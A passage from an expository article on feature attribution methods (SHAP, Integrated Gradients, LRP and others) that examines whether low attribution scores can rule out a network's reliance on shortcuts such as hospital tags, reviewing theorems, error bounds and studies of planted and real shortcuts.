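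The set of all features helps with this last step. Its term appears in the first part with weight $1/d$, and its $v_S$ is $f$ itself because no features are averaged out. The proof must then show that the other terms don't cancel this term. That would be easy if the order of averaging over groups of features never mattered, but with correlated features it can. The paper uses the theory of Lie algebras, which deals with operations whose order matters, to prove that the other terms still can't cancel it.

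Theorem 6 is compatible with the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns scores at a single input. However, Theorem 6 may not cover small changes to the tag, because the extended support contains only tag values that occur in the data. If every tag in the data is either absent or fully bright, the engineer cannot infer from zero scores how the model treats an image in which the tag has faded to 0.8.

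IG with a single baseline has a similar property, which follows from its formula. At each point on the straight line from the baseline to an X-ray, the tag's IG score is proportional to the sum of the model's gradients with respect to the tag up to that point. If the score is zero at every point, the gradient is zero all along the line. So if the tag's score is zero at every image in a box that contains the baseline, a smooth model doesn't depend on the tag anywhere in that box. This requires scores for the images between the baseline and each X-ray, which the extended support may not contain.

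Plain gradients can miss reliance even at every point of the extended support. Suppose again that the tag is always absent or fully bright, and that a network's output is flat near both values but rises from 0 to 1 in between. The gradient for the tag is zero at every X-ray and every recombination of X-rays, although adding the tag reverses the diagnosis. *Null importance* (2026) notes that a model that doesn't depend on a feature anywhere also has no local reliance on it. The converse fails for this network, which depends on the tag but has no local reliance on it at any X-ray if the changes are small enough.

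### Shuffling the columns

The engineer can create inputs from the extended distribution by putting the data in a table with one row per patient and one column per feature, then randomly permuting each column separately. Each column keeps the same values, but the features are now independent of one another. Running ordinary SHAP software with this table as both the baseline and the inputs to explain gives the aggregate score that Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend.

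In the nine-cell example, a quarter of the shuffled images fall in the corners, so shuffling raises the tag's aggregate score from 0 to 0.083. An engineer who looked only at the original data would see a score of 0 and have no warning.

If an X-ray's whole tag is treated as one column and the rest of the image as another, shuffling puts some patients' tags on other patients' scans. The engineer could then compare the outputs before and after the swap, without computing attributions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that there are better ways to eliminate features, and offer their method as a fix for people who already use aggregate SHAP.

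### How small the average has to be

Estimated scores are rarely exactly zero, and nobody can check every point of the extended support. Theorem 11 therefore deals with small averages. Suppose that the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and that both the baseline and the inputs come from the extended distribution. If feature $j$'s aggregate SHAP score is at most $\varepsilon$, then there is a function $g$ that ignores the feature and satisfies

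$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - g(X))^2\big] < d^2\varepsilon,$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $X$ comes from the extended distribution.

This bound is weak. A constant output of 0.5 ignores every feature, and its squared error is at most 0.25, because no output between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from it. The theorem is therefore informative only if $d^2\varepsilon$ is below 0.25. With ten features, the aggregate score has to be below 0.0025, and with a hundred features, below 0.000025. The requirement is stricter for a rare disease. If the network's average predicted probability is 5%, a constant output of 0.05 has a mean squared error of at most 0.0475, so with ten features the aggregate score has to be below 0.000475.

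Much of the bound's weakness comes from the last step of the proof. Bhattacharjee and colleagues first show that the mean squared error is at most $d^2$ times the mean *squared* SHAP score. They then replace the squared scores with absolute scores, which are at least as large because all the scores lie between −1 and 1. This makes the bound much looser when the scores are small. With ten features and a score of 0.01 or −0.01 at every input, the theorem's bound is 1, which is useless, but the bound from the squared scores is 0.01. An engineer who wants a guarantee should therefore report the root mean square of the scores instead of the mean absolute score. The table shows how small each has to be before its bound improves on a constant output of 0.5.

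| Number of features | Mean absolute score | Root mean square score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.000025 | 0.005 |
| 50,176 (an image of 224 by 224 pixels) | 0.0000000001 | 0.00001 |

The thresholds in the right-hand column can't be relaxed in general. Suppose that each of $d$ independent features is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the model outputs 1 if an even number of them are −1 and 0 otherwise. Changing any one feature always switches the output between 0 and 1, so a model that ignores a feature can do no better than always output 0.5. But knowing some of the features doesn't help predict the output unless all of them are known, so only the last feature that SHAP adds changes the average output, by 0.5 up or down. Each feature comes last in a fraction $1/d$ of the orders, so its SHAP score is $0.5/d$ or $-0.5/d$. With a hundred features,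 every score has a size of 0.005, although the model relies on each feature as heavily as a model can.

The scores in this example are small because SHAP divides the effect of an interaction equally among the features involved. No scores cancel, and the data cover the whole extended support. Few trained networks are likely to combine all their inputs in a single interaction. If the features are independent and no interaction involves more than $k$ of them, the factor $d^2$ in the bound for squared scores falls to $k^2$. In a model without interactions, the mean squared SHAP score equals the error from ignoring the feature. But the engineer would need to know $k$ to use the smaller bound, and there is no ready way to find it for a deep network.

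The nine-cell example shows how loose the bounds can be when there are only two features. The error from ignoring the tag is 0.069 over the shuffled images, while the bound from the squared scores is 0.11. The bound in Theorem 11 is 0.33, which is looser than the bound of 0.25 that holds for any model.

### An average error can hide a large one

Even with a small bound on the average error, a network can depend heavily on the tag for some patients' images. For example, the mean squared error would be 0.01 if the tag made no difference to 96% of images and switched the output between 0 and 1 for the other 4%. (This assumes that the tag is present half the time, so that the best output for those 4% of images without looking at the tag is 0.5.)

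The average is also over shuffled inputs, which may be quite unlike the real ones. Suppose half of real patients have all of ten symptoms and the other half have none. After shuffling, only 1 row in 512 has all ten or none. The function $g$ could have a mean squared error of only 0.001 on the shuffled rows but about 0.5 on the real patients, if nearly all its errors fell on those rare rows. The guarantee carries over to real data better when shuffling produces many realistic rows. In the nine-cell example, half the shuffled images are combinations that occur in the data, so the mean squared error on the data can be at most twice the error on the shuffled images.

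### KernelSHAP

Theorem 12 extends the result to KernelSHAP, which most people use in place of exact SHAP. If the aggregate KernelSHAP score on the shuffled data is at most $\varepsilon$, the squared-error bound becomes $d^2(\varepsilon + \eta)$. The extra term $\eta$ measures how far the computed aggregate scores are from the values they would approach with unlimited data.

The proof expresses KernelSHAP's limiting score as a weighted sum of the same averages $v_S$, then repeats the argument for SHAP. This argument requires only nonnegative weights on the sets containing the feature and a weight of $1/d$ on the set of all features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that the theorem holds whether or not KernelSHAP approximates SHAP well. However, as Janzing and colleagues note, a regression over all the sets with KernelSHAP's weights gives the Shapley values exactly, a result from 1988.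 The two methods therefore agree in the limit, and $\eta$ amounts to an approximation error.

For the engineer, $\eta$ is the harder number to obtain. It shrinks to zero as the data grow, but the theorem gives no rate, and the fast convergence seen in earlier experiments doesn't establish its size for a particular network. With ten features, the bound is useful only if $\varepsilon + \eta$ is below 0.0025, so a computed score of zero isn't enough if the error might be 0.01.

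### Retraining with correlated features

All these results concern one trained model, and hospitals retrain their models. Suppose every X-ray carries both a metal token and a printed label, and either is enough to identify the hospital. A network can use either one and reach the same accuracy on the data. If the current network uses only the label, the token's scores are correctly zero over the whole extended support. The next network, trained on the same images from a different random start, may use the token instead.

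In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study this instability in feature rankings. Suppose training can produce one model that relies more on the token and another that relies more on the label. If the same ranking is used for both models and puts either feature first, it must be wrong about one of them. To be right about every model, a ranking has to change between models or leave such pairs tied.

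Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models, each made of many decision trees, on a standard breast cancer dataset with 30 features. Two of the features, the worst perimeter and the worst area of the cell nuclei, have a correlation of 0.98. The SHAP ranking of these two features differed in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected if the order were random. Part of the instability across the dataset came from testing each model on different patients. Using the same test set for every model reduced the number of feature pairs whose order changed more than 10% of the time from 162 to 102, out of 435.

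Both of those features had high average scores, so the reversals don't show how often retraining turns an unused feature into a used one. A clearer example of such a change comes from lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. Lasso tends to keep one of a group of strongly correlated features and set the coefficients of the others to exactly zero, and a slightly different sample can change which one it keeps. A zero score is then correct for the fitted model, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a retrained model will use the feature.

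In their introduction, Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although SHAP and IG have both properties. The theorem limits what we can infer about a single model from its attribution scores, with or without retraining.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the absolute SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models to get stable rankings. In their tests on synthetic data, this reduced ranking reversals between correlated features to below 1%. The averages describe what models of this kind tend to use, which may be what a scientist wants to know. But an engineer responsible for one network needs that network's scores, and must recompute them whenever the hospital retrains it.

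## How often do attributions mislead on trained networks?

The impossibility theorem concerns the worst networks in a class, which ordinary training may rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages, first over a family of simple formulas and then over trained networks. Other researchers have trained networks to use a shortcut, then checked whether attributions reveal it.

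### Wrong signs in a family of parabolas

Proposition 3.10 of the impossibility paper covers one-feature models of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $n$ is fixed and at least 2, and $a$ is drawn for each model from a standard normal distribution. The input is $x = 1$, and the user wants to know whether a small increase in $x$ would raise or lower the output. According to the proposition, the sign of any complete and linear attribution gives the wrong answer for between a quarter and a half of the models if the baseline average of $X^n$ is between 1/2 and 1.

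Take $n = 2$ and a baseline that is uniform between −1.5 and 1.5, so that $X$ averages 0 and $X^2$ averages 0.75. The score is then

$$\phi(f) = f(1) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)] = (a - 1) - 0.75a = 0.25a - 1,$$

while the slope at the input is $2a - 1$. The slope is positive when $a$ is above 0.5, but the score is positive only when $a$ is above 4. The sign is therefore wrong for every $a$ between 0.5 and 4, which is about 31% of the models. With $a = 1$, for example, the output at the input is 0 and the average output is 0.75, so the score is −0.75, yet increasing $x$ raises the output.

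The proposition also needs the baseline average of $X$ to be zero or negative, because its proof leaves that average out. If the baseline is the single value 0.8, for example, then $X^2$ is 0.64, which meets the stated condition, but the sign is wrong only for $a$ between 0.5 and 0.556, or about 2% of the models.

The result is also narrower than the main theorem, which covers every function of the scores. In the example with the uniform baseline, the slope equals $8\phi + 7$, so someone who knew the formula could calculate the slope exactly from the score. Just moving the cutoff from 0 to −0.875 would always give the right direction. Nobody has such a formula for a neural network, but a better cutoff might help there too, so a fair experiment has to try many cutoffs.

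### Eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues tried 40 cutoffs in their experiments on real data. They used five tabular datasets, on wine origin, credit approval, chess endings, *E. coli* proteins and abalone age, and three sets of small images, showing handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and objects and animals (CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset from different random starts, and computed SHAP, IG, gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME scores for 20 test inputs per network.

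To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each input, varying only one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on the copies. For the recourse task, they checked whether the output was higher on average after increasing the feature or after decreasing it. For the spurious features task, they counted a feature as influential if the output varied more across the copies than it did in 80% of the cases measured on 100 other inputs.

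The ROC curves for SHAP and IG are close to the diagonal in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME do much better than guessing on some tabular datasets. On images, all five methods are close to the diagonal. The results are similar when the features vary by as little as 1% or as much as 50% of their range.

IG generally did worse with a baseline of zeros (the average of the data, for the tables) than with each feature's minimum as the baseline. One possible reason is that the average baseline gives an influential feature a low score when its value is close to average. Suppose a linear model has two features with coefficients of 1 and 0.2, and their values are 0.1 and 2 standard deviations above average. With the average baseline, their scores are 0.1 and 0.4, so the less influential feature scores higher. If both features have a minimum of −3, the minimum baseline gives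 them scores of 3.1 and 1.0, which is the right order. In a linear model, SHAP gives the same scores as IG with the average baseline, so it also ranks these features in the wrong order. Dividing each score by the feature's distance from the average would correct this, but applying a cutoff to the raw scores does not.

These curves average over features and inputs, so they show that the methods often fail on networks from ordinary training. The experiment measures whether high scores pick out the most influential features. That doesn't quite test the engineer's inference that a score near zero means no influence, because a feature outside the top fifth can still affect the output.

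The experiments were also small. Each network supplied about 200 decisions (20 inputs with roughly ten features each), about 40 of them on influential features. Even if the decisions were independent, the area under one network's curve would vary by about 0.05 through chance alone. The paper shows the curves but doesn't give their areas, so a modest advantage over guessing would be hard to see.

### Single pixels

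The image results are the least relevant to hospital tags, because each feature was a single pixel and the researchers tested only ten pixels at a time. Changing one pixel by 10% of its range hardly affects most image classifiers, so the pixels that counted as influential may have had only slightly more effect than the others. A tag covers many pixels, and a network can respond strongly to all of them together even if it barely responds to each one alone.

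IG had a further disadvantage on the digits. The pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so both of its baselines were the same black image. Most pixels in an MNIST image are also black, so IG gives them all a score of zero, and no cutoff can separate the influential black pixels from the others.

The experiments also had no planted shortcuts. The researchers could measure how the output responded to each feature, but they had no network trained to use a particular spurious feature and no matching network that ignored it.

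### Planted shortcuts

In an ordinary photograph, it is hard to know which pixels an attribution should highlight, because a network may use cues that no human would think of. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) avoids this problem by using constructed images. Its dataset has six classes of geometric shape, such as filled circles and empty triangles, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes share the same distribution of backgrounds, and the networks reach about 99% accuracy. If the backgrounds are independent of the shapes, swapping the background can change a network's answer in at most about 2% of cases. An attribution that highlights the background is therefore probably wrong about what decides the class.

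When researchers plant a shortcut, they can instead be certain that the network does use a particular feature. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) planted three shortcuts: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blur over the background. Their images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. They used the check from the first section to sort the networks into spurious and normal ones.

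They tested gradients, SmoothGrad, IG and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. To compare heatmaps, they used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Their three measures were:

- *Known spurious signal detection* compares a spurious network's heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the shortcut. A high value is good.
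- *Cause for concern* compares spurious and normal networks on images without the shortcut. A high value is bad, because the heatmaps would give a user no warning.
- *False alarm* compares the two kinds of network on images with the shortcut. A high value is bad, because a user could mistake a normal network for a spurious one. A variant compares the normal network's heatmap with the ideal one.

The table gives the average similarities for the hand X-rays.

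| Shortcut and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm, against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
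| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network used it and the image contained it. They did far worse with the blur. Adebayo and colleagues note that *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, AAAI 2022) had reached the same conclusion about shortcuts that are hard to see. An engineer who sees no sign of a shortcut in a heatmap therefore has little reason to rule out a subtle one. The blur figures need some caution, because another table in Adebayo and colleagues' appendix seems to report the same comparison for blurred hand X-rays and gives similarities between 0.49 and 0.92. The paper doesn't define that table's labels.

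### False alarms on clean networks

The heatmaps of normal networks also resembled the ideal heatmap for a network that uses the tag. For IG, the similarity was 0.46, compared with 0.67 for the spurious networks. On the dog photographs, the normal networks' gradient maps were even closer to the ideal (0.76) than those of the spurious networks (0.71). An engineer with no other network for comparison could easily draw the wrong conclusion from such a map.

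Some of these alarms may have been partly right. A network counted as normal if adding the tag rarely switched its answer to the associated class. The tag could still have changed the probabilities without changing the answer, and a nonzero score for it would then be correct. Earlier studies found that guided backpropagation's maps hardly depend on the weights in a network's higher layers, which would help to explain why the method produced similar maps for spurious and normal networks.

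The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the methods do not reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect. But on the tag task, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so the maps of spurious and normal networks were only weakly similar by the paper's own scale. These differences might warn a user that something is wrong, or they might be no larger than those between two normal networks with different random starts. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

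### Two hundred people

The same team also tested whether people could use the explanations. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups and warned only one about possible spurious signals.

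Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Others saw TCAV scores, which measure how strongly a class responds to a concept, such as "has a tag", that the user defines with example images. A third group saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
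|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning about what kind of fault to look for, no group rejected the spurious networks. With the warning, only the TCAV group did, giving them a median rating of 2. Heatmaps helped somewhat, since unwarned participants who saw them rated the spurious networks 3, a point below the normal ones, while the control group rated both 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital might well go ahead with a network that got that rating. The warning did not change the median rating given by participants who used heatmaps.

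TCAV can test a concept only after someone has thought of it, so it had an advantage in the study that an engineer can't count on. The study also covered only one feature-attribution method and one kind of image, so it tells us little about how well people would do with SHAP scores for a table of patient records.

### A classifier in place of the user

A reply came later in 2022. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that heatmaps contain more information about shortcuts than these results suggest, and that the earlier measures can't detect it. They applied the measures to artificial heatmaps. Maps of pure noise got 0.965 for known signal detection, while perfect maps got 1. For cause for concern, the noise got 0.996 and the perfect maps 0.991. A measure that hardly distinguishes a perfect explanation from a random one is no guide to which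 methods work. (Adebayo's team had found almost no similarity between random pictures. The index depends on the scale of the pixel values, so the two teams may have prepared their heatmaps differently.)

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human user with a neural network classifier. For each shortcut, they trained 100 spurious networks and 100 normal ones to recognise simple shapes, and computed IG heatmaps for them. They trained the classifier on heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind had produced a given map. They then tested it on new images and the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would be right half the time.

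| Shortcut | Accuracy on flat shapes (dSprites) | Accuracy on rendered 3D scenes (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 80% | 100% |
| Vertical stripe | 83% | 100% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 99% |

The classifier did better than guessing even on images that lacked the shortcut and came from classes unconnected with it. Its accuracy on these images was 59% to 69% for the flat shapes and at least 98% for the 3D scenes. People could see nothing unusual in these heatmaps.

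These results are compatible with the impossibility theorem because they are averages over networks from one training procedure. The classifier could also use a whole heatmap at once, whereas the ROC experiments judged each pixel by its own score. An accuracy of 83% would be valuable, because if the error rate were the same for networks that rely on the feature and networks that don't, a finding of no reliance would lower the probability of reliance from 20% to about 5%.

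But the classifier needed 70 networks that were known to use the shortcut. Someone who knows the shortcut well enough to train them could instead add it to some images and check whether a network's output changes. The experiment also doesn't show that a classifier trained on stripes would detect a network that uses hospital tags. The spurious and normal networks were trained on different sets of images, so the classifier may partly have detected that difference rather than use of the shortcut. Ruling this out would require networks that were trained on images with the shortcut but did not come to rely on it.

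### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues ran similar tests on text in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2022). They inserted artificial words into the training data as shortcuts and checked whether attribution methods ranked those words highly. No method was reliable throughout. According to *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025), the 2022 results showed that each method's success varied with the type of shortcut and depended heavily on the settings.

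Eshuijs and colleagues used actors' names in film reviews as a less artificial shortcut. They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to classify reviews as positive or negative. In 0.3% of the training reviews, they inserted the name of either an actor who appeared only in positive reviews or one who appeared only in negative reviews. The model correctly classified 84% of positive test reviews with their original names, but only 54% with the "negative" actor's name. When 1% of the training reviews contained a shortcut, the model misclassified every test review in which the actor's name was associated with the opposite sentiment.

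The team then used attributions to detect the shortcut. They took 1,000 positive reviews and scored the name in each twice, once with the "negative" actor and once with a random name that had no link to either label. A good method should give the actor clearly higher absolute scores. LIME and the team's own method, Head-based Token Attribution, both separated the two kinds of name better than IG at all the shortcut frequencies tested. Head-based Token Attribution finds the attention heads (the components that carry information from one word to another) that push most strongly towards a label, and traces what they carry back to individual words.

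This test is closer to the engineer's question than one that only checks whether a shortcut stands out, because it includes names the model has no reason to use. LIME's advantage makes sense, since LIME alters the text and measures how the output changes. IG instead moves along a straight line between lists of numbers that represent words, and most points on that line don't correspond to any text.

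LIME and the new method had similar AUCs, but the new method's scores for the two kinds of name were further apart relative to their spread. Users have to choose a cutoff between the two groups, so a rough choice would do less harm with the new method. It also needed only one run of the model per review, compared with 3,000 for LIME. When the team disabled the attention heads it had identified, the average loss of accuracy from misleading names fell from 30 percentage points to 6, which is good evidence that those heads were responsible for much of the model's reliance on the shortcut.

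The methods still had considerable help in this comparison, because the researchers knew that the shortcut was a name and where it was in each review. They also studied only one kind of shortcut, in a model far smaller than today's. They caution that their method could mislead if a model gathers information from a whole sentence at the sentence's last word.

### Shortcuts that are missing from the input

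An attribution can also miss a shortcut because the input doesn't contain it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the training images of sheep. The network learned to rely on the square and often classified sheep without it as cows. For one such mistake, the researchers computed a heatmap with Grad-CAM, which uses the activity and gradients in a late layer of the network. The heatmap highlighted the sheep and did not show that the network relied on the square.

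Their remedy is to look for the cause in the training data. They find the training images that most influenced the mistaken prediction, then compute which pixels of those images account for the influence. In this case, the method pointed to a training image of a sheep and highlighted the red square. The comparison with Grad-CAM is a single example, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

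SHAP can detect a shortcut that is absent from the input if the baseline contains it. Suppose SHAP treats the corner of the image as one feature, the network's output for "sheep" is 1 with the square and 0 without it, and half the training images have the square. An empty corner then gets a score of −0.5 if the baseline is the training images, and 0 if it is ordinary photographs without the square. An engineer who tests a pneumonia network using only untagged X-rays, as both inputs and baseline, will therefore always get a score of 0 for the tag.

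In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found a similar difference between what is present and what is absent in GPT-2, although they studied features inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They edited sentences by either adding a clause that expressed an opinion or deleting the one word that did, then checked whether attribution scores could identify the internal features whose activity had changed. The AUC was 0.792 for additions but 0.520 for deletions, which is hardly better than guessing. A likely reason is that the features that had responded to a deleted word were mostly inactive in the remaining sentence.

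They also changed 116 of these features directly and measured the effect on the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful". The sizes of the SHAP and IG scores correlated with the sizes of the effects at only 0.26 to 0.28. When the scores came from a small neural network that read the features, SHAP, IG and a gradient-based method correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80. Near-zero scores from three methods are therefore weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

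However, the low correlations with the effects may not be due entirely to the attribution methods. The scores explained the output of separate classifiers, which the researchers had trained to predict sentiment from the internal features, while the effects were changes in GPT-2's own choice of words. A feature can influence the classifiers without influencing GPT-2's word choice, or the reverse, so even a perfect explanation of the classifiers could have correlated poorly with the effects.

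## Why have attributions still found real shortcuts?

Attributions have also led researchers to shortcuts that nobody planted. In the best-known cases, a heatmap highlighted a suspicious part of the image, and the researchers then established that the model relied on that part by altering it and seeing the output change.

### A copyright tag on photographs of horses

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs in 20 classes. A Fisher vector classifier is an older type of model that applies a linear rule to statistics about many small patches of the image. The network was much better on average, but the two did almost equally well on horses, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%.

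To see what each model used, the researchers applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts with the model's output and passes it back layer by layer. In its basic form, each unit $j$ divides its score $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a unit with a score of 0.6 whose two inputs contributed 2 and 1 passes back 0.4 and 0.2 to them. The pixel scores add up to the output itself rather than to its difference from a baseline average, so the impossibility theorem as stated does not cover LRP.

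On a photograph of a horse, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse. The Fisher vector model's heatmap highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag. Removing the tag completely changed the Fisher vector model's heatmap but hardly changed the network's.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) edited photographs to test how the tag affected the models' predictions. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) About a fifth of the horse photographs carry the tag. Cutting it out significantly weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" decision but left the network's virtually unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits would show that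 the Fisher vector model relied on the tag even if LRP's attributions were wrong.

The same paper introduces SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into clusters so that a person can review a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. The Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps fell into four groups. One centred on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, one for portrait photographs and one for landscape.

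SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the deep network. Software had padded the photographs at the edges to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding, and changing the padding method strongly affected its output.

### Markers on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had trained them on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this set-up with 408 positive X-rays from an online collection, mostly figures from scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost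 half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Valencia.

That loss suggested a shortcut but didn't identify it. The team computed heatmaps with Expected Gradients, a version of IG that averages over many baselines, in this case the negative training images. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted arrows, image corners, the diaphragm, and the left and right markers, whose style differed between the sources.

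The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap lowered the log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive image and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one, multiplying its odds by about a million. Any pasted patch might disturb a network, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57, more than all but four of 1,000 random patches did.

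These figures come from a few X-rays, which is enough to show that a network uses the markers at least sometimes. DeGrave and colleagues favoured Expected Gradients partly because methods of this type are "provably guaranteed to attribute importance to important pixels". As the first section explained, IG's guarantee holds only when the input and a single baseline differ in one feature. The marker result doesn't depend on the guarantee, because the swap tested the network directly. But anyone concluding that the network ignored the unhighlighted regions would need it.

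### Models trained without labels

Many developers now build classifiers on top of a model that someone else trained without task labels. Such a model turns each image into a list of numbers, and a shortcut in it can affect every classifier that uses those numbers. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts with BiLRP. This method computes the similarity between two images by summing the products of their corresponding numbers, then divides it among pairs of patches, one from each image.

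Their first case was a COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match medical images with captions. BiLRP traced the similarity between COVID-positive X-rays to written annotations on both images. The classifier correctly classified every NIH image in the test set, but it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative images from the online collection that supplied the positives. That pattern fits a reliance on annotations, but it doesn't show that annotations caused the errors, because the two sources differ in many other ways.

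The team's other checks varied in how directly they tested the suspected feature:

| Task and model | Main evidence in the heatmaps | Change in the images | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks, CLIP | A text logo | A logo on every image | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| Trucks, SimCLR | The truck | A logo on every image | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Trucks, BarlowTwins | The truck | A logo on every image | 80.2% | 80.2% |
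| Fish, BarlowTwins | People holding the fish or nearby | Only images with people, classes rebalanced | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Factory defects, D2Neighbors | The defect, plus fine background detail | Smoother resizing | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The scores are accuracies, except in the last row, which gives the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall). The logo test is the most convincing because it only adds a logo to the same images, and accuracy fell only for the model whose heatmaps had highlighted text. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most to text brought its accuracy on images with logos back to 85.0%. The fish test is weaker evidence because it uses different images, which may be harder for other reasons. An ordinary supervised network also lost two points on them.

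D2Neighbors flags a product as defective if its picture is far from pictures of good products. The smoother resizing removed the fine detail that the model had picked up, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the images before they reached the model restored its F1 score to 0.93.

### Finding a shortcut and clearing a model

These successes are compatible with the impossibility theorem because finding a shortcut requires much less than ruling one out. To show that a model relies on feature $j$, one needs a single pair of inputs:

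$$\text{there are } x, x' \text{ differing only in feature } j \text{ with } |f(x) - f(x')| \ge \varepsilon.$$

The Ferrari with and without the tag is such a pair. To clear the model, one has to show that

$$|f(x) - f(x')| < \varepsilon \text{ for all relevant } x, x' \text{ differing only in feature } j.$$

One experiment can prove that a model uses a feature, but proving that it doesn't means ruling out its use on every relevant input. Attributions can therefore be valuable for suggesting which features to test, even if they miss most of the features the model uses. Suppose a network uses 5 of 1,000 possible features, and 2 of those 5 are among the 20 with the highest attribution scores. Testing those 20 finds both, whereas testing 20 features at random would find 0.1 on average. But the network also uses 3 of the other 980 features, so a claim that it uses none of them would be false.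 A low score reduces the chance that a given feature is used only from 0.5% to 0.3%.

False alarms do little harm because follow-up tests weed them out, but missed features get no follow-up test. *Detect*, a testing tool from *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026), illustrates both points. An image generator gives the tool thousands of adjustable features, such as eyebrow shape. The tool uses gradients or SmoothGrad scores to select the most influential features, then changes each one in turn and measures the change in the classifier's output. Chen and colleagues define a spurious feature by the existence of one pair of images, much as in the first formula. They also treat every feature outside the selected set as negligible, based on the scores alone.

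The aeroplane padding shows how that step can go wrong. Researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing the padding, which SpRAy later revealed. In 2015, Bach and colleagues had even listed aeroplanes among the classes for which their deep network used the least context, based on the ratio of the average LRP score outside the object's bounding box to the average inside. Padding lies outside the box, so a low ratio would have given an engineer no reason to test it. The two papers may have used different networks, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other.

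We also can't use the published cases to estimate how often attributions miss a shortcut, because a shortcut that no heatmap reveals usually goes unreported. To estimate the miss rate, we need networks whose shortcuts are already known, such as the planted ones in the last section.

### Inputs that nobody tried

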